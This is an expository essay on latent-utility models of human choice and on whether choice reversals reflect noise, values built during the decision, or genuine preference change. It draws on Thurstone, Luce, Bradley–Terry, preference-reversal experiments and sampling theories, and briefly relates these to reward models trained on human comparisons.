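# Noise, construction and genuine change in latent-utility models of human choice

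## Why the same person chooses differently when asked twice

People who face the same choice twice often choose differently, even when the options have not changed. Suppose Ruth sees pairs of snacks on a screen, picks the one she would rather eat from each pair, and gets one of her picks at the end of the session. Early on, she chooses crisps over chocolate. Twenty minutes and eighty pairs later, the same pair comes up and she chooses the chocolate. Psychologists use tasks much like this one. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, analysed a long run of snack pairs in which every item appeared several times. According to Strzalecki (2025), in *Stochastic Choice Theory*, people reverse a substantial fraction of their choices whether days or minutes separate the two occasions.

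There are three main explanations. On the noise account, Ruth's liking for each snack stayed the same all session, and on one of the two occasions she misjudged it or pressed the wrong key. On the construction account, she works out how good each snack seems as she decides, from whatever comes to mind, and different things came to mind the second time. On the change account, the choices she made during the session changed what she likes. More than one of these can be true of the same person in the same session.

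### Revealed preference and latent utility

Economists have traditionally inferred preferences from choices, a method they call revealed preference. If Ruth takes the crisps when she could have had the chocolate, she reveals that she prefers crisps. An economist can then give each snack a number, its utility, with the higher number going to the snack she prefers. Latent utility is an unobserved number for how much a person values an option, and the analyst infers it from choices. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) note that preferences recovered this way can be used to predict what people will do in new situations and to judge whether an economic policy is desirable.

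The traditional method assumes that a person given the same options will always make the same choice. Ruth's first choice requires crisps to have the higher utility, and her second requires chocolate to. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that no single utility function is consistent with all of the responses.

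People's choices vary more when two options are close in value, and they choose the better option more often as the gap widens. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues trace this regularity back to experiments on judging brightness and loudness. Exact indifference doesn't explain such a gradual shift. If Ruth were exactly indifferent, she could give either answer, but a few more crisps in the packet should make her take the crisps every time. So analysts who want to keep the idea of utility usually predict the probability of a choice instead of the choice itself.

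### Thurstone, Luce and the Bradley–Terry formula

The psychologist Louis Thurstone took this step in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. An observer who compares the same two things on successive occasions gives different judgments, so Thurstone concluded that the impression each thing makes must fluctuate. He called this impression the "discriminal process". Its most frequent level is the option's scale value, and its spread is the "discriminal dispersion". On each occasion the observer picks whichever option makes the stronger impression. If crisps usually impress Ruth more than chocolate does, she usually takes them, but now and then the crisps impress her less than usual and the chocolate more, so she takes the chocolate.

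Thurstone's law turns the frequency of choices into a distance between scale values:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the two scale values, σ₁ and σ₂ are the dispersions, and x₁₂ is the proportion of times the person chooses option 1, converted to standard deviations on a normal curve. The correlation r covers cases where the two impressions move together. In Thurstone's example, a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both of two handwriting specimens. In his simplest version, Case V, the dispersions are equal and r is zero, so the distance between S₁ and S₂ is √2 × x₁₂ dispersions. If Ruth takes the crisps 76% of the time, x₁₂ is about 0.71, which puts the crisps one dispersion above the chocolate.

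This is a random utility model, in which each option's utility has a random part and the person picks the option with the highest total. Thurstone deliberately did not say what the fluctuation is. Readers could call the process "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical," and he thought of the scale itself as an artificial construct. His equation therefore fits equally well whether Ruth's liking is fixed and she misreads it or the liking itself changes.

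The psychologist Duncan Luce approached the problem in 1959 by starting from observable choices. His choice axiom implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If Ruth takes crisps three times as often as chocolate when those are the only two snacks, she should still do so when someone adds cashews, even though she will now take each less often. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, explains that every option i therefore has a positive number vᵢ, and the probability of choosing i from a set is vᵢ divided by the sum of the v's in that set.

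With only two options, Luce's rule becomes vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ), a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Analysts often rewrite it by setting v = eᵘ, which gives the form that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents as the standard one for training AI systems on human judgments:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

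In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing one option over another is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) of the difference in their latent utilities.

| Utility of crisps minus utility of chocolate | Probability that Ruth takes the crisps | Probability that two independent answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

The last column is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability in the middle column. A person who definitely prefers crisps, by one unit of utility, will still contradict herself in about four out of ten pairs of answers, so one reversal is very weak evidence that anything about Ruth has changed.

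Each extra unit of utility multiplies the odds of choosing an option by e, about 2.72. So if crisps are one unit above chocolate and chocolate is one unit above raisins, crisps are two units above raisins, and the model gives a probability of 0.88 that Ruth will choose crisps over raisins, even if she has never faced that choice. Such predictions are much of the model's appeal, but they also restrict the behaviour the model allows, and people could turn out to violate them.

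Thurstone's and Luce's models give nearly the same predictions for pairs of options, though the models look unrelated. Yellott explains that the predictions match exactly if the difference between Thurstone's two fluctuations follows a logistic rather than a normal distribution. The psychological explanations behind the models can still be quite different. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) classifies models of variable choice by where they put the randomness. In a random utility model, the utilities vary and the person always picks the option with the highest utility. In a fixed utility model, the utilities stay the same and the rule for choosing is random. In a random preference model, the person moves between whole sets of preferences, each of which would determine the choice by itself.

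It can also be unclear whether the probabilities describe variation between people or within one person. The economist Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that he built discrete-choice analysis, now a standard tool for predicting choices such as how people travel, from the work of Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. In his account, the probabilities come from a distribution of tastes across a population. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes this variation between people from variation in one person's choices. If a hundred people each answer once and 73 take the crisps, all hundred might be consistent, or every one of them might vary as Ruth does.

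### The three accounts in one notation

It helps to write the three accounts as parts of a single sum. For a snack x at trial t, let

mₜ(x) = u(x) + sₜ(x) + hₜ(x)

and let Ruth take the crisps whenever

mₜ(crisps) − mₜ(chocolate) + eₜ > 0.

The momentary value mₜ is the value that guides this decision. Its stable part is u. The part sₜ varies with what she samples while deciding, such as memories, attributes of the snack and comparisons with the other one. It averages to zero over many occasions, because any lasting average belongs in u. The part hₜ is the effect of her past choices, and it starts at zero. Response error, eₜ, makes her response differ from her preference at that moment.

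The noise account sets s and h to zero, so Ruth's momentary value is u on every trial and e must produce every reversal. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) expresses this idea in terms of money. If the crisps are worth $1.20 to Ruth, she chooses between them and a sum of money as if they were worth $1.20 plus some random distortion. With a distortion of minus 30 cents, she will accept $1 instead of the crisps, which is a mistake by her own standards.

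The construction account sets h to zero, and its pure form sets e to zero as well. In an example from Zylberberg and colleagues, someone sees French fries and realises they are craving something salty, so saltiness starts to count in the decision. Ruth may have wanted salt at the first trial and been thirsty by the second, in which case both her answers accurately reported what she wanted. Versions of this account differ on how the computation works. In a drift-diffusion model, for instance, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a bound. In the more radical versions of the account, u is only the average of many such computations.

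The change account sets s to zero and, in its pure form, e as well. It explains Ruth's reversal a little awkwardly, because if choosing a snack raises its value, taking the crisps once should make her more likely to take them again. The reversal therefore has to come from the other pairs she saw. Say crisps start at 1.0 and chocolate at 0.8, and each choice adds 0.15 to the snack she takes and subtracts 0.15 from the one she leaves. After she takes the crisps, the values are 1.15 and 0.65. If she then twice chooses cashews over crisps, crisps fall to 0.85. If she also twice chooses chocolate over rice cakes, chocolate rises to 0.95, and she takes the chocolate when the original pair returns.

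All of these terms can be nonzero on the same trial. Suppose u favours the crisps by 0.5, and sampling, past choices and response error each push 0.2 towards the chocolate on the second trial. The total is −0.1, so Ruth takes the chocolate, but she would have taken the crisps if only two of the three pushes had been present. The reversal can't sensibly be attributed to any one of them. It is more useful to ask how much each term contributes to the variation in her choices over a whole session.

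The hardest terms to separate are s and h. Zylberberg and colleagues use the word "mindset" for the desires, priorities and goals that shape a valuation, and they expect a mindset to outlast a single decision. If Ruth craves salt for ten minutes, her choices during that time will resemble each other even if none of them influenced the next. The term h covers only the part of her present value that would be different if she had chosen differently before. Economists call this causal effect state dependence and distinguish it from a persistent taste that drives both the earlier choice and the later one.

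### Independent responses and identifiability

Repeated responses are independent and identically distributed (iid) if they share one fixed probability and do not depend on each other. For Ruth, this would mean a 0.73 chance of choosing crisps every time the pair appears, whatever she picked before and however long ago. Researchers often assume this without saying so. *From single decisions to sequential choice patterns* observes that research on value-based decisions usually analyses trials as if they were independent.

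Under the change account, choices are not iid, because every choice changes the probabilities of later ones. But finding that choices are not iid does not establish the change account, because a craving that lasts ten minutes also makes neighbouring answers resemble each other, as does a spell of tiredness in which Ruth makes more slips. Finding that choices are iid does not establish the noise account either, because a person who samples completely fresh considerations at each trial would also produce iid choices.

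That last case is a problem of identifiability, which is whether unlimited data would determine a model's parameters or distinguish the model from its rivals. Some failures of identifiability are harmless. For example, adding 5 to the utility of every snack leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged, so choices cannot determine the absolute level of utility. Similarly, Thurstone's generous mood raises both options together and cancels out when they are compared, which is why the correlation r in Case V cannot be recovered from choices, as Yellott proves.

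The main problem in Ruth's case is separating sampling (s) from response error (e), because her choice depends only on their combined effect. If both are drawn afresh at each trial, either one alone could produce her 73%, and so could any mixture. A million more repetitions would measure the 73% very precisely but would not show how much each contributes. An analyst can get further by assuming a particular distribution for the noise, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues warn that such assumptions may drive the results, and that choices alone cannot verify them because utility is latent.

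### Why the answer matters

The noise account favours predicting Ruth's next choice by averaging all her past ones. On the construction account it helps to know whether she is thirsty, and on the change account her recent choices count for more. Welfare judgments depend even more on which account is right. A canteen manager who wants to stock what Ruth really likes can ignore a slip. But if she wanted the chocolate when she took it, ignoring that choice overrides a real desire, and if choosing has changed her tastes, the manager has to decide whether her earlier or later preferences should count. The same problem arises for reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score an AI system's outputs, commonly using the Bradley–Terry formula. Lambert notes that people's preferences may shift while they label many examples in a row, although the modelling treats those examples as independent.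 In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) think it can be defensible to train on the choices of an annotator who picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, since that may be a weak but real preference. They also point out that random utility models do not distinguish this case from one where the choices follow the order of the answers on the screen, which a reward model should not learn.

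## The view that utility is stable and choices are noisy

The best argument for the noise account is that people's preferences vary as their judgments of brightness and loudness do, reversing less often as the difference between the two options grows. If someone's likings are stable but she sometimes misjudges them, she should mix up only the snacks she likes about equally. Psychologists use the term "psychometric function" for the curve that relates the size of the difference to the share of correct choices.

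*Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, by Moscati, describes a 1949 experiment by the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee. Ten Harvard students and five National Guardsmen decided whether to bet 5 cents that they could beat various poker hands by rolling five dice. Mosteller and Nogee offered the same bets repeatedly and treated a player as indifferent to a bet that the player accepted half the time. They calculated utilities from these points of indifference, with the utility of declining set at 0 and that of losing 5 cents at −1. If a player has one chance in three of winning and is indifferent when the prize is 12 cents, then ⅓ × u(12¢) − ⅔ = 0, so 12 cents has a utility of 2.

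The method produced a utility curve for every player except one student, who chose too erratically. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices about more complicated bets, and the predictions were rough but in the right direction. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out in *Time Will Tell* that the players sometimes took the option with the lower estimated utility, but did so less often when the gap in estimated utility was larger.

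Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people 100 pairwise questions on two occasions. They compared expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability, with several more elaborate theories. For many people, they could not show that the elaborate theories did better. This fits the noise account, since a simple stable utility plus error explained these people's choices about as well as a more complicated preference did.

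An analyst who infers utilities from choices and then uses them to explain the same choices is arguing in a circle. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, avoided this by estimating each person's utilities from one set of choices and testing them on another. They gave 103 students in Zurich 20 pairs of lotteries once each to estimate each student's attitude to risk. The students also saw 37 other pairs four times each, scattered through the session. All but three students changed their answer on at least one of these repeated pairs, although students gave the same answer all four times in 81% of cases. Answers were more consistent for pairs with a larger average gap in estimated utility between the two lotteries, with a correlation of 0.71 across the 37 pairs. But the gap explained only about 5% of the variation in how consistently individual students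 answered individual pairs. Some of that weakness is unavoidable, because four answers are a very coarse measure of consistency.

### Where the noise gets in

The noise account puts all of Ruth's inconsistency into the single term e, but she can go wrong at several points. She might misperceive the options, for instance by misjudging how full the packet of crisps is. She might see the packet correctly but misjudge how much she would enjoy the crisps. Or she might know she wants the crisps but press the key for chocolate. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, adds memory lapses, and his true-and-error model gives each choice problem one error rate that covers all these errors.

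*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) gives a clear example of perceptual noise. Each option is a QR code, and codes with more black squares are worth more. The person clearly wants more money but can't count 441 squares at a glance, so they sample some squares and guess. In the worked example, the guess costs them 16 euros.

Slips of the finger probably explain very little of the noise. In the Zurich experiment, students contradicted themselves on about 50% of the pairs with very close utilities and 1.5% of the pairs with utilities far apart, but a finger should slip equally often on both. If students slip with a small probability q on each answer, a fraction of about 4q of their sets of four answers will contain a contradiction, so the 1.5% rate limits q to at most about 0.4%. The other contradictions have to come from errors of perception or valuation. A clearer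 display, such as the number of crisps printed on the packet, would reduce errors of perception but would not help Ruth work out how much she would enjoy the crisps.

### Reading a value through an imprecise code

Errors of perception and valuation may both arise because the brain has too little capacity to represent every quantity precisely. An efficient code distinguishes most finely among the quantities that come up most often. Rafael Polanía, Michael Woodford and Christian Ruff applied this idea to the values people place on food. If most of the snacks Ruth comes across are middling, she should be better at telling apart two middling snacks than two superb ones, even when the gap in utility is the same. A plain logit, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with fixed noise, predicts the same error rate for both pairs.

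Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Woodford worked out a related model for choices about money, which they describe as a model of cognitive imprecision. A person chooses between C dollars for certain and a probability p of getting X dollars. Each amount produces an internal reading, which varies around the logarithm of the amount with standard deviation ν. The person also has a sense of which amounts are usual, and the logarithms of those have variance σ². The best guess about an amount combines the reading with this background knowledge, and gives the reading a weight of β = σ² / (σ² + ν²). If the person values every dollar equally and takes the gamble whenever p times the guess for X exceeds the guess for C, then

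P(gamble) = Φ( [ln(X/C) − (1/β) ln(1/p)] / (ν√2) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

With perfectly precise readings, β is 1, and an even chance of X is worth taking when X is more than twice C. With β = 0.8, X has to be more than about 2.4 times C for the person to take the gamble more often than not. The person therefore looks risk-averse, but only because they tend to guess that unusual amounts are closer to the usual ones than they are.

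Unlike the imprecision model, a plain logit with the same linear utility has the person switch at exactly twice C. Multiplying all the stakes by ten also makes errors much rarer in the logit, because the difference between the options grows tenfold, whereas in the imprecision model only the ratio X/C matters. If an experimenter widens the range of amounts in the session, σ² in the imprecision model can rise as the person gets used to the new range, which changes the choice between the same two options. An observer could easily mistake this for a change in taste. Under the imprecision model, averaging many of a person's choices also doesn't always recover stable utility, because averaging removes random error but leaves the bias.

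### Paris, Rome and one dollar

A traveller can't decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, and would choose each half the time. If she can have Paris or Paris plus a dollar, she always takes the dollar. But adding a dollar to the Paris trip hardly changes how often she chooses it over Rome. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen in 1958. In a version by the statistician Leonard Savage, a child hesitates between a bicycle and a pony, and still hesitates when offered another bicycle that has a bell.

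Now suppose that the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference in their utilities. The traveller picks Paris and Rome equally often, so their utilities must be equal. It follows that

u(Paris + $1) − u(Rome) = u(Paris + $1) − u(Paris).

Paris plus a dollar has the same utility advantage over plain Paris as over Rome, so it must have the same probability of being chosen over each, whatever the shape of the curve that converts utility differences into probabilities. If the dollar is worth 0.01 units of utility, the Bradley–Terry model puts that probability at 50.25%. For the probability against plain Paris to reach 99%, the dollar would have to be worth about 4.6 units, and then the traveller would also choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome 99% of the time.

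The noise account can avoid this problem by dropping the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose the traveller misjudges Paris by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and separately misjudges Rome by a similar amount. Her error about Paris applies equally to Paris plus a dollar, so it cancels when she compares the two. That leaves only her error about the dollar, which might have a standard deviation of 0.004. Paris plus a dollar is then 2.5 standard deviations ahead of plain Paris, and she chooses it 99.4% of the time. Her errors about Paris and Rome don't cancel, so she chooses Paris plus a dollar over Rome only 50.3% of the time. In Thurstone's law, this corresponds to a correlation r very close to 1 for the two versions of Paris.

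He and Natenzon study a general family of models that includes this one:

P(i over j) = F( [u(i) − u(j)] / d(i, j) )

Here F is an increasing curve and d(i, j) measures how different the options are. With correlated normal errors, d is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. Dividing by d makes similar options easier to compare. He and Natenzon prove that the whole family has one testable implication for choices between pairs. If someone picks i over j 60% of the time and j over k 80% of the time, these models imply that they pick i over k more than 60% of the time. Models based on utility differences alone imply more than 80%. Because d can vary between pairs, predicting how often Ruth would choose crisps over raisins requires knowing how hard she finds it to compare them, as well as her utilities for each.

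People seem to find similar things easier to compare. He and Natenzon describe an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo, who asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. The inmates picked the slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time when the two had similar shapes, and 67% of the time when the smaller one had a different shape but the same area as before.

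Data pooled across people can produce the same pattern for a different reason. If half of all travellers always prefer Paris, half always prefer Rome, and everyone would rather have an extra dollar, the group will show exactly the Paris and Rome percentages even though no individual's choices ever vary. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. On a single scale of utility, the last figure should have been above 84%. Si shows that a mixture of perfectly consistent people, some of whom like chocolate and some fruit, would produce these numbers. In both datasets Si tested, differences between people were enough to explain the violations.

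So the pattern has to appear in individuals' repeated choices, and in the Zurich experiment it does. In one pair of lotteries, one was slightly better than the other whatever happened. If such a small gap had made the students choose almost at random, about seven in eight would have contradicted themselves over four answers, but only 4 of the 103 did. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that this is a problem for models that add a separate error to each option's utility. They point to models in which a person's attitude to risk varies between occasions, since people with any attitude to risk will choose a lottery that is certain to be better.

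This rescue makes the noise account resemble its rival. The shared error has to be a fluctuation in how good Paris seems, because a slip of the finger is as likely with two trips to Paris as with Paris and Rome. The traveller could be misreading a fixed value or working out a new value each time. Tversky's own answer, elimination by aspects, works without any stored total. The person picks one attractive feature at random, with better features more likely to be picked, and rejects any option that lacks it. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give the features unique to Paris and to Rome a weight of 1,000 each and the dollar a weight of 1. Only the dollar distinguishes the two Paris trips, so the traveller always chooses the one that includes it. The traveller chooses Paris plus a dollar over Rome with probability 1,001/2,001, or 50.02%.

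### Randomising on purpose

People might also give different answers because they want to. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this with 80 students in Los Angeles. In one part of the experiment, questions about lotteries came up three times, far apart and without warning, and 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. In a later part, the experimenters told the students in advance that they would face each question three times in a row, and 71% still changed their answer at least once. In both parts, almost all of the inconsistency was on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. In the first part, 29% of the students paid 5 cents at least once to let a simulated coin decide. Afterwards, most of the students who had changed their answers in the later part wrote that they had done so deliberately,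 typically to hedge.

Varying one's answers can be a way to hedge even though the experimenters paid out on only one randomly selected round. Someone who answers A, B, A gets lottery A with probability two-thirds if one of those three rounds is selected. For a person who follows expected utility theory, this mixture can't be better than the better of the two lotteries, because its expected utility is a weighted average of theirs. But a person who is unsure how cautious to be, and judges each option by its worst case, may prefer a mixture. Lottery A might be worth $4 to her if she is cautious and $8 if she is bold, with the values reversed for lottery B. She values either lottery at $4, but a half-and-half mixture might be worth about $6 to her in both moods. Her preferences are stable, as in the noise account, but her answers vary because she is hedging, not because she makes mistakes.

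Agranov and Ortoleva's argument depends on the assumption that no new noise enters when the same question comes up three times in a row. They acknowledge that their data can't rule out a model in which utility fluctuates even then. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think fresh noise is quite plausible, because someone who draws on memory to judge a lottery may draw on different memories a few seconds later. They accept that some people like to randomise when an experiment makes that option obvious, but they disagree with Agranov and Ortoleva about ordinary reversals, where the repeats are far apart and unannounced.

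The Zurich experiment tested that case directly. After the repeated choices, the students saw each pair again and could choose an urn that would give them the first lottery with probability 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, the same proportions that four repeated answers can produce. Students chose a genuine mixture 945 times, but the proportion they chose matched their earlier answers in only 15% of those cases. If they had been randomising independently in the proportions they later chose, about 40% of the cases should have matched. The expected figure is not higher because even a fair coin, for example, gives exactly two heads in four tosses only three times in eight. In 61% of the 945 cases, the student who chose a mixture had earlier given the same answer all four times.

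People also seem unwilling to pay much for randomness. In another experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, 221 people online could leave some of their choices to a coin. They did so 12% of the time when the coin was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost between 10 and 50 pence, and 165 never paid for it. At the end, 31 people said they had noticed the repeated questions and had not tried to be consistent. Ten of these mentioned hedging or something similar, and twelve said they had changed their minds. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney ran an experiment to separate the possible reasons for choosing a mixture, and found that noisy choice explained most mixtures and a taste for mixing only a small share. Deliberate randomisation is therefore probably a minor cause of reversals like Ruth's, though it could matter more when people know that a question will be repeated.

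### Whether practice removes the noise

The economist Charles Plott proposed that people have stable preferences but have to find out what they are. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people new to a task act on impulse and make many mistakes. With practice, feedback and a reason to take care, their choices come to match their preferences. Ruth's reversals early in a session would then be weak evidence about her tastes, and an economist who wanted to learn her tastes should wait until she had tried the snacks and had something at stake.

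Agranov and Ortoleva think their results count against this view, because 71% of their students were still inconsistent late in the experiment. On the four hardest questions, 39% to 51% of students contradicted themselves early on, and 33% to 48% did so later. When the experimenters asked one of the questions three times in a row for ten times the money, half of the students still gave different answers, about the same share as before.

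However, this is a weak test of Plott's idea. The students didn't learn the results of their lotteries until the session was over, so they had repetition without feedback. Some were also varying their answers on purpose, and there is no reason to expect practice to stop that. A fairer test would let people experience the results of their choices many times and then measure whether the reversals gradually disappear.

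Even if people's choices became more consistent with practice, that would not establish the noise account. Ruth might become consistent because she has discovered how much she likes crisps, or because practice has given her a settled opinion she didn't have before. Giving similar people different kinds of practice would help distinguish these explanations. If they were all discovering preferences they already had, the kind of practice should affect how quickly their choices settle but not, on average, which snacks they end up choosing.

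## The view that values are computed during the decision

If utility is stable, two ways of asking about it should give the same ranking, apart from errors. Someone who would rather play one bet than another should also put a higher price on it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to lead people to choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

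Lichtenstein and Slovic asked 173 students to choose between two bets in each of six pairs and, about an hour later, to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Each pair had a safer bet, which they called a P bet, for probability, and a riskier one, which they called a $ bet. In one pair, the P bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the $ bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average payoffs were almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The students chose the P bet 51% of the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the $ bet. When they chose the $ bet, they asked more for the P bet only 6% of the time.

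Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether simple error could explain this lopsided pattern. Suppose a share p of students truly prefer the P bet, and all students misreport their preference with one fixed probability when choosing and another when pricing. The observed answers then give p(1 − p) = 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they rated the preferences they later reversed as just as strong as the others.

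The reversals persisted when 14 students played for real money and answered every question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Random error matters little in some cases. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose a P bet over a $ bet all three times. He priced the P bet at 400 points each time, the most it could pay, but priced the $ bet higher every time, at 500, 650 and 550.

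Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. To price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, but not far enough. A choice has no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic concludes more generally that people often build their preferences while answering instead of reading them off a "master list". He cites an experiment in which only 10% of reversals came from choices that ran in a circle, while the other 90% came from prices that disagreed with choices, mostly because people overpriced the $ bet. In another experiment, replacing the cash prizes with things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two cut reversals from 41% to 24%, which makes sense if a question about money draws attention to amounts of money.

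These results are hard to explain with the earlier sum, in which momentary value is a stable part u plus sampling and the effects of past choices. The sampling term averages to zero, so it cannot consistently raise the price of the $ bet. To explain the higher price, proponents of the construction account have to let u depend on the question, with one long-run average for choosing and another for pricing, and proponents of the noise account have to assume that people's errors are biased when they name prices.

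### Whether the reversals are errors

Slovic recounts that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding of preference reversals and listed thirteen possible flaws in it, including that the experimenters were psychologists. They controlled for these flaws, and the reversals remained.

Error explains some preference reversals. Schmidt and Hey (2004), in *Are Preference Reversals Errors?*, classify a considerable fraction of them as pricing errors and find that errors in choosing play only a minor role. Lichtenstein and Slovic's calculation assumes that everyone has the same error rates, which *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* does not. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the P bet and picks it 90% of the time, but prices are so noisy that people price it higher only 55% of the time. Then 40.5% of people will show the usual reversal, choosing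 the P bet but pricing the other bet higher, and 5.5% will show the opposite one, although nobody's preference depends on the question. Of 323 earlier experiments, only 20% gave results statistically incompatible with stable preferences, even under that paper's strictest assumptions about noise.

However, group totals are a weak test. When the same paper linked each person's choices to their own valuations, it rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 datasets. This result depends on assuming that preferences and noise are normally distributed. The direction of the discrepancies also varied, with people looking more cautious when choosing in about half the datasets and more cautious when valuing in the other half.

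Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, measured each person's preferences repeatedly, using both choices and stated values. Their $ bet gave a 25% chance of £50, and their P bet gave an 80% chance of £12. The 184 participants chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and various sure sums, four times per sum, so that the value they placed on each bet could be inferred from their choices. They also stated a value for each bet four times.

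| How the values were obtained | Usual reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from repeated choices | 12 people | 1 person |
| Stated directly | 117 people | 1 person |

Eighty-five people chose the P bet all eight times but typically valued the $ bet at more than £12, the most the P bet could pay. Noise can't plausibly produce that. But the top row supports the noise account, because in their choices alone, almost everyone behaved as if they had one stable ranking and some random error. The inconsistency appeared when people switched from choosing to stating a value.

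Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, try to explain even preference reversals with a single set of preferences. A P bet is nearly a sure sum, so people can price it fairly accurately. A $ bet is hard to compare with any sure sum, so people's prices for it are pulled towards the middle of the range on offer, which is usually more than the bet is worth to them. If this is right, the reversals should disappear when people value the bets by stating probabilities of winning instead of prices. When Shubatt and Yang tested this, the reversals did disappear in the group as a whole. Their theory keeps utility stable but, like the construction account, holds that an answer depends on which comparisons a person makes to reach it.

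Markets can also remove the reversals. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people bid for bets in an auction with immediate feedback. The usual reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds bids generally agreed with choices. Plott's idea that people discover their preferences through practice predicts this. A later result is harder to reconcile with his idea. *Market Experience Eliminates Some Anomalies* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2006) found that the usual reversals vanished after some market experience, and that further experience produced reversals in the opposite direction. People were cutting their bids after bad results. If they had been discovering a preference they already had, they should have stopped when their bids matched it.

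### How a value might be put together

Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory to explain how people construct values. In this theory, a person splits the question into smaller ones, such as "what is good about having this mug?" and "what else could I do with the money?", and answers them from memory one at a time. Recalling answers to the earlier question makes it harder to recall answers to the later one, so the earlier question has more influence on the value.

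People who have just received a mug typically want at least twice as much money to part with it as other people would forgo to get one. Johnson and colleagues found that owners tended to think about the mug's merits early, while people without a mug thought first about the money. When the experimenters made people consider the mug's merits and the money in the opposite order, the difference in value disappeared. This is stronger evidence than a list of reasons collected afterwards, since people might make up reasons to fit an answer they have already given.

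Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown's theory of decision by sampling assumes no inner scale of value. A person judges an amount by comparing it with a few others that come to mind, and its value is its rank among them. Suppose Ruth sees a packet of crisps for $1.80 and remembers five snack prices: $0.80, $1.00, $1.50, $2.00 and $3.00. The crisps cost more than three of the five, so they score 3/5, or 0.6, for expensiveness. At $1.20 they would score 0.4. Raising the price from $2.10 to $2.90 would not change the score, because she remembers no price in between. If she had just been in an airport and remembered $2.00, $2.50, $3.00, $3.50 and $4.00, the $1.80 packet would score 0 and seem a bargain.

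The theory also explains why judgments vary. If Ruth recalls only one of the first five prices, at random, she will find $1.80 expensive 60% of the time and cheap 40% of the time. Two such judgments will disagree 48% of the time, although neither her memories nor the price has changed.

To test decision by sampling, Stewart, Stian Reimers and Adam Harris changed the range of amounts people saw in an experiment. The utility curves they estimated changed shape as the theory predicted. But a later collaboration between psychologists and economists found the same effect in experiments where the theory predicted none. Their simulations suggested that the effect could arise from fitting a slightly wrong model to the choices. The original result is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it first appeared.

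Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend's decision field theory explains the variation through attention. At each moment, a person attends to one aspect of the options, and their preference shifts towards whichever option is better in that respect. Suppose crisps beat chocolate by 3 points on saltiness and lose by 2 on sweetness, and Ruth chooses once either snack is 6 points ahead. She takes the crisps if she starts by thinking about salt twice in a row, and the chocolate if she starts by thinking about sweetness three times in a row. If she attends to each aspect half the time, her preference shifts towards the crisps by an average of half a point per moment, but the individual shifts vary widely around that average.

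The same mechanism explains the choice between Paris and Rome in much the same way as elimination by aspects. Attending to food or museums can favour either city, but nothing the traveller attends to can favour a trip to Paris over the same trip plus a dollar.

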